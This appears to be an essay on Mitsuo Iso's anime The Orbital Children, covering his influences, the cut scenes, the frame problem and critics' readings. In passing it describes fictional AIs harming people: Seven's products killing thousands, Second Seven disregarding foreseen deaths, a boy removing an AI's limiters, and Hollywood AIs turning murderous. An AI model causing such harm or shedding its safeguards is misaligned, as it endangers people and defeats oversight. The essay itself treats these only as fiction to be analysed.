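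Iso has said that the stories that moved him as a child were about rescue rather than noble death. This helps explain why Touya rescues Konoha in the last episode. Iso had proposed something similar in the 1990s, when he worked on *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, a series about teenagers who pilot giant living machines. In his version of the ending, a boy named Shinji enters one of the machines to bring back a girl who has lost her body and fused with the machine. The series ended differently, and Iso put part of his idea into the last episode of *Den-noh Coil*.

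Kenichi Yoshida, who designed the characters of *The Orbital Children*, names Hayao Miyazaki's *Future Boy Conan* (1978) as another influence. In Full Frontal's interview *The God of Anime Designs*, he calls the series fundamental for both himself and Iso. It follows a boy who repeatedly rescues a girl in a world already ruined by war. Iso's first plot would have left his child characters in a similar position, but in the final version the rescue still happens and the disaster is prevented.

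### Science fiction and accurate prediction

Netflix Anime published an interview with Iso around the time of the release, and the entertainment site We Got This Covered quotes much of it. "Sci-fi is basically about predicting the future," he says. He adds that he has fun thinking about how the future will be, wants viewers to have fun with it too, and finds it a bit boring to aim only for reality. He also complained to Gigazine that science fiction had come to demand too much accurate prediction. He seems to enjoy prediction as a game but dislike having it judged on accuracy.

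The series' setting fits this attitude. In its history, companies began developing Mars in the 2010s, which viewers in 2022 knew had not happened. Seven's surge in 2034 is part of the same invented history, so there is no good reason to treat that date as Iso's forecast for real AI.

During production, Iso listened to the people in charge of scientific research before deciding whether to use an idea. He kept to some basic rules but put fun ahead of realism. Yoshida, who designed the spacesuits, says that in his job he approaches things "as half-lies and half-truth". After Iso told him that early drafts looked too serious or too much like *Gundam*, the long-running robot franchise, Yoshida based the suits on a parka and added a life-support system. Partway through the design, Iso was so impressed by the zip-off gloves on SpaceX's suits that they added the same feature.

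Iso does make one real-world prediction that shaped the plot. In the Netflix interview, he says that space will soon become commercial and that ordinary families will then go there, which is why he made children the main characters. The prediction is also the basis for the story's space hotel and the contest winner's visit to it. Older space anime mostly sent researchers and soldiers to space, which he thought was "very '20th century'". His prediction was reasonable when he made it, because SpaceX had flown four private passengers around the Earth in September 2021, though all of them were adults.

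According to Yoshida's interviewer, Iso doesn't want people to class the series as science fiction. Yoshida guesses that this is because the label would stop children from seeing the series as a world of its own, which agrees with what Iso took from *Gravity*. Dropping the label would also free Iso from an audience that expects accurate predictions.

Yoshida hopes the series will have an effect on real space travel. He chose it from 14 possible projects that Iso showed him in 2016, because he thinks people have given up on living in space without having tried it. He wants children to become interested in space, and jokes that it's too late for adults. In the epilogue, Mina's broadcasts get much of the world's youth interested. Iso has stated a more modest hope, that viewers will enjoy thinking about the future.

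### His remarks about real AI

Iso's comments on real AI are brief. In the Netflix interview, he bets that children will use the products that come from space and AI in unexpected ways, some of which will confound adults. Because this prediction is about the users, it would hold for a very simple AI as well as a superintelligent one. Touya is an extreme example, since he hacks the limiters off what is more or less a toy, and the result is nearly bad. Iso sounds pleased by the prospect of unexpected uses, but he doesn't say that all of them will turn out well.

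Iso's other comment is in the Gigazine interview, where he says the work touches on the AI concept of a frame. The best-known use of the word in AI research is in the "frame problem", which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They wanted programs to reason about actions using logic. A program that moves a red block needs a statement that the block is in a new place, but it also needs statements that the block is still red, that the other blocks haven't moved, and so on. Writing down everything that an action leaves unchanged soon becomes impractical.

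The philosopher Daniel Dennett later widened the problem with a story about a robot that has to fetch its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The robot pulls out the wagon that the battery is on. It knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but it hasn't worked out that the bomb will come along. Its designers build another robot that checks every consequence of its actions, and this one is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls when the bomb goes off. A mind therefore has to ignore nearly everything without first checking whether each thing can be ignored.

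The frame in the series resembles Dennett's version because Second Seven also leaves out something that matters. But Dennett's first robot failed to see what would happen, while Second Seven can foresee the deaths and still not count them. That is a fault in its values, which an AI could have even if it were extremely good at working out consequences. Modern language models have also made the 1969 problem less pressing, since they learn from huge amounts of text that a moved block keeps its colour. The question of whose deaths an AI counts does not go away in the same way. Iso borrowed a real concept, but the story's most interesting use of it goes beyond the original problem.

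Iso made both remarks in early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so he was not reacting to the chatbots that have since made AI familiar to most people. Neither is about whether a real AI could escape human control or whether governments should limit AI's intelligence. The limiter laws are gone by the end of the series, but it would be a mistake to treat that as Iso's view on real policy.

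Two other Japanese interviews have headlines that suggest stronger views. On 11 February 2022, Gadget Tsushin asked in its headline whether the AI revolt is Hollywood's own wish. On 29 January, Mu Plus, the website of an occult magazine, asked whether the occult might become humanity's hope. Both ideas fit the series, where the AI can be persuaded and a text that most people dismiss as occult nonsense comes true. But editors usually write headlines, and these two are questions, so they are weak evidence of what Iso believes.

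### The scenes he cut

In interviews around the release, Iso said that his original version ran to six hours and that he tried to cut it to the two hours of a regular film. He ended up with three hours after dropping events from before the accident, scenes of daily life in space, and several scenes near the end that he considered important to the plot and themes. He told Gigazine that the story is complete as it stands but that he would love to release a director's cut.

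Fuminori Honda, the president of the studio Production +h, told Full Frontal that the client had ordered six 20-minute episodes but Iso's script was too interesting to fit. He therefore describes the result as a short work made longer rather than a long one compressed. This is compatible with Iso's account, since three hours is half of what Iso had planned and one and a half times what the client had ordered. Honda agrees that the schedule and budget forced them to cut material Iso had already storyboarded, and he too would like to make a complete version if he had the time and money.

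The cuts matter for interpretation because viewers disagree most about the end of the series. Iso may have deliberately left open whether Seven planned everything, and why Second Seven tells Touya that saving Konoha is not important. Or he may have written a scene that settled these questions and then run out of money for it. The same uncertainty applies to Nasa's rushed story.

### How critics read the story

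Cormack's January 2023 article for Anime News Network, *Not Every Artificial Intelligence is Out To Kill You*, also makes a comparison with Hollywood. It contrasts the murderous AIs of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* with anime's stories about AI, which are often more cheerful. The article's examples include some exceptions, such as the berserk AI that takes over a skyscraper in *Cyber City Oedo 808*.

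*The Orbital Children* is also an awkward example of a story about harmless AI. Seven's products killed thousands of people, and for most of the story its successor, Second Seven, is on course to kill far more. The story differs from the Hollywood films in how people deal with the AI. UN2.1 tries to blow Second Seven up, which achieves nothing, and then the people on the station talk to it.

Cormack takes the series to be about a godlike, omniscient AI and how it might see humanity. But Konoha comes back to life after realising that there are things Seven can't predict, so "omniscient" is too strong. Cormack's comparison with Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End* (1953) is more useful. In Clarke's book, the world's children leave their parents behind and merge into a vast cosmic mind, and the Earth is destroyed as they go. Konoha is about to do much the same with Second Seven when Touya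 persuades her to stay. Iso follows Clarke's ending until the last step and then departs from it, just as he did with his own first plot.

Dupree and Jing take the message to be that people can always change a grim future for the better, though they may have to look far beyond their own perspective and biases to see how. This is close to the bright future that Iso told Gigazine he wanted, and their point about perspective fits his interest in frames. "Always" is too strong, since most of the children born on the Moon have died before the story starts.

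SF Encyclopedia calls the series optimistic and technophilic, despite its reservations about capitalism. For example, Deegle makes Touya recite a speech to the new arrivals thanking the company for "valuing people over profits". So Iso expects companies to open up space, but he doesn't seem to expect them to behave well. The entry also notes that Earth is not everyone's cradle. For Touya, growing up means leaving space for the first time and going down to the planet he hates.

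According to the entry, the story's answer is "No" to two questions besides that of the greater good: whether adults should filter what children learn, and whether it is admirable to sacrifice oneself for a cause. The answer about filtering agrees with Iso's cheerful view of children who use technology in ways adults didn't expect. But his remark was about children, so it doesn't show that he would train a real AI on everything.

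SF Encyclopedia's reading of self-sacrifice in the series matches Iso's taste for rescue stories. Nasa's death for the Poem looks like a waste, and Touya talks Konoha out of sacrificing herself. But the series seems to reject self-sacrifice only for humans. Iso still gives a noble death to the drone Dark-Bright, which burns up with the station after getting the survivors to safety. Cormack notes that the robot hero of *Astro Boy* also gave his life to save the Earth, in the last episode of the 1963 series.
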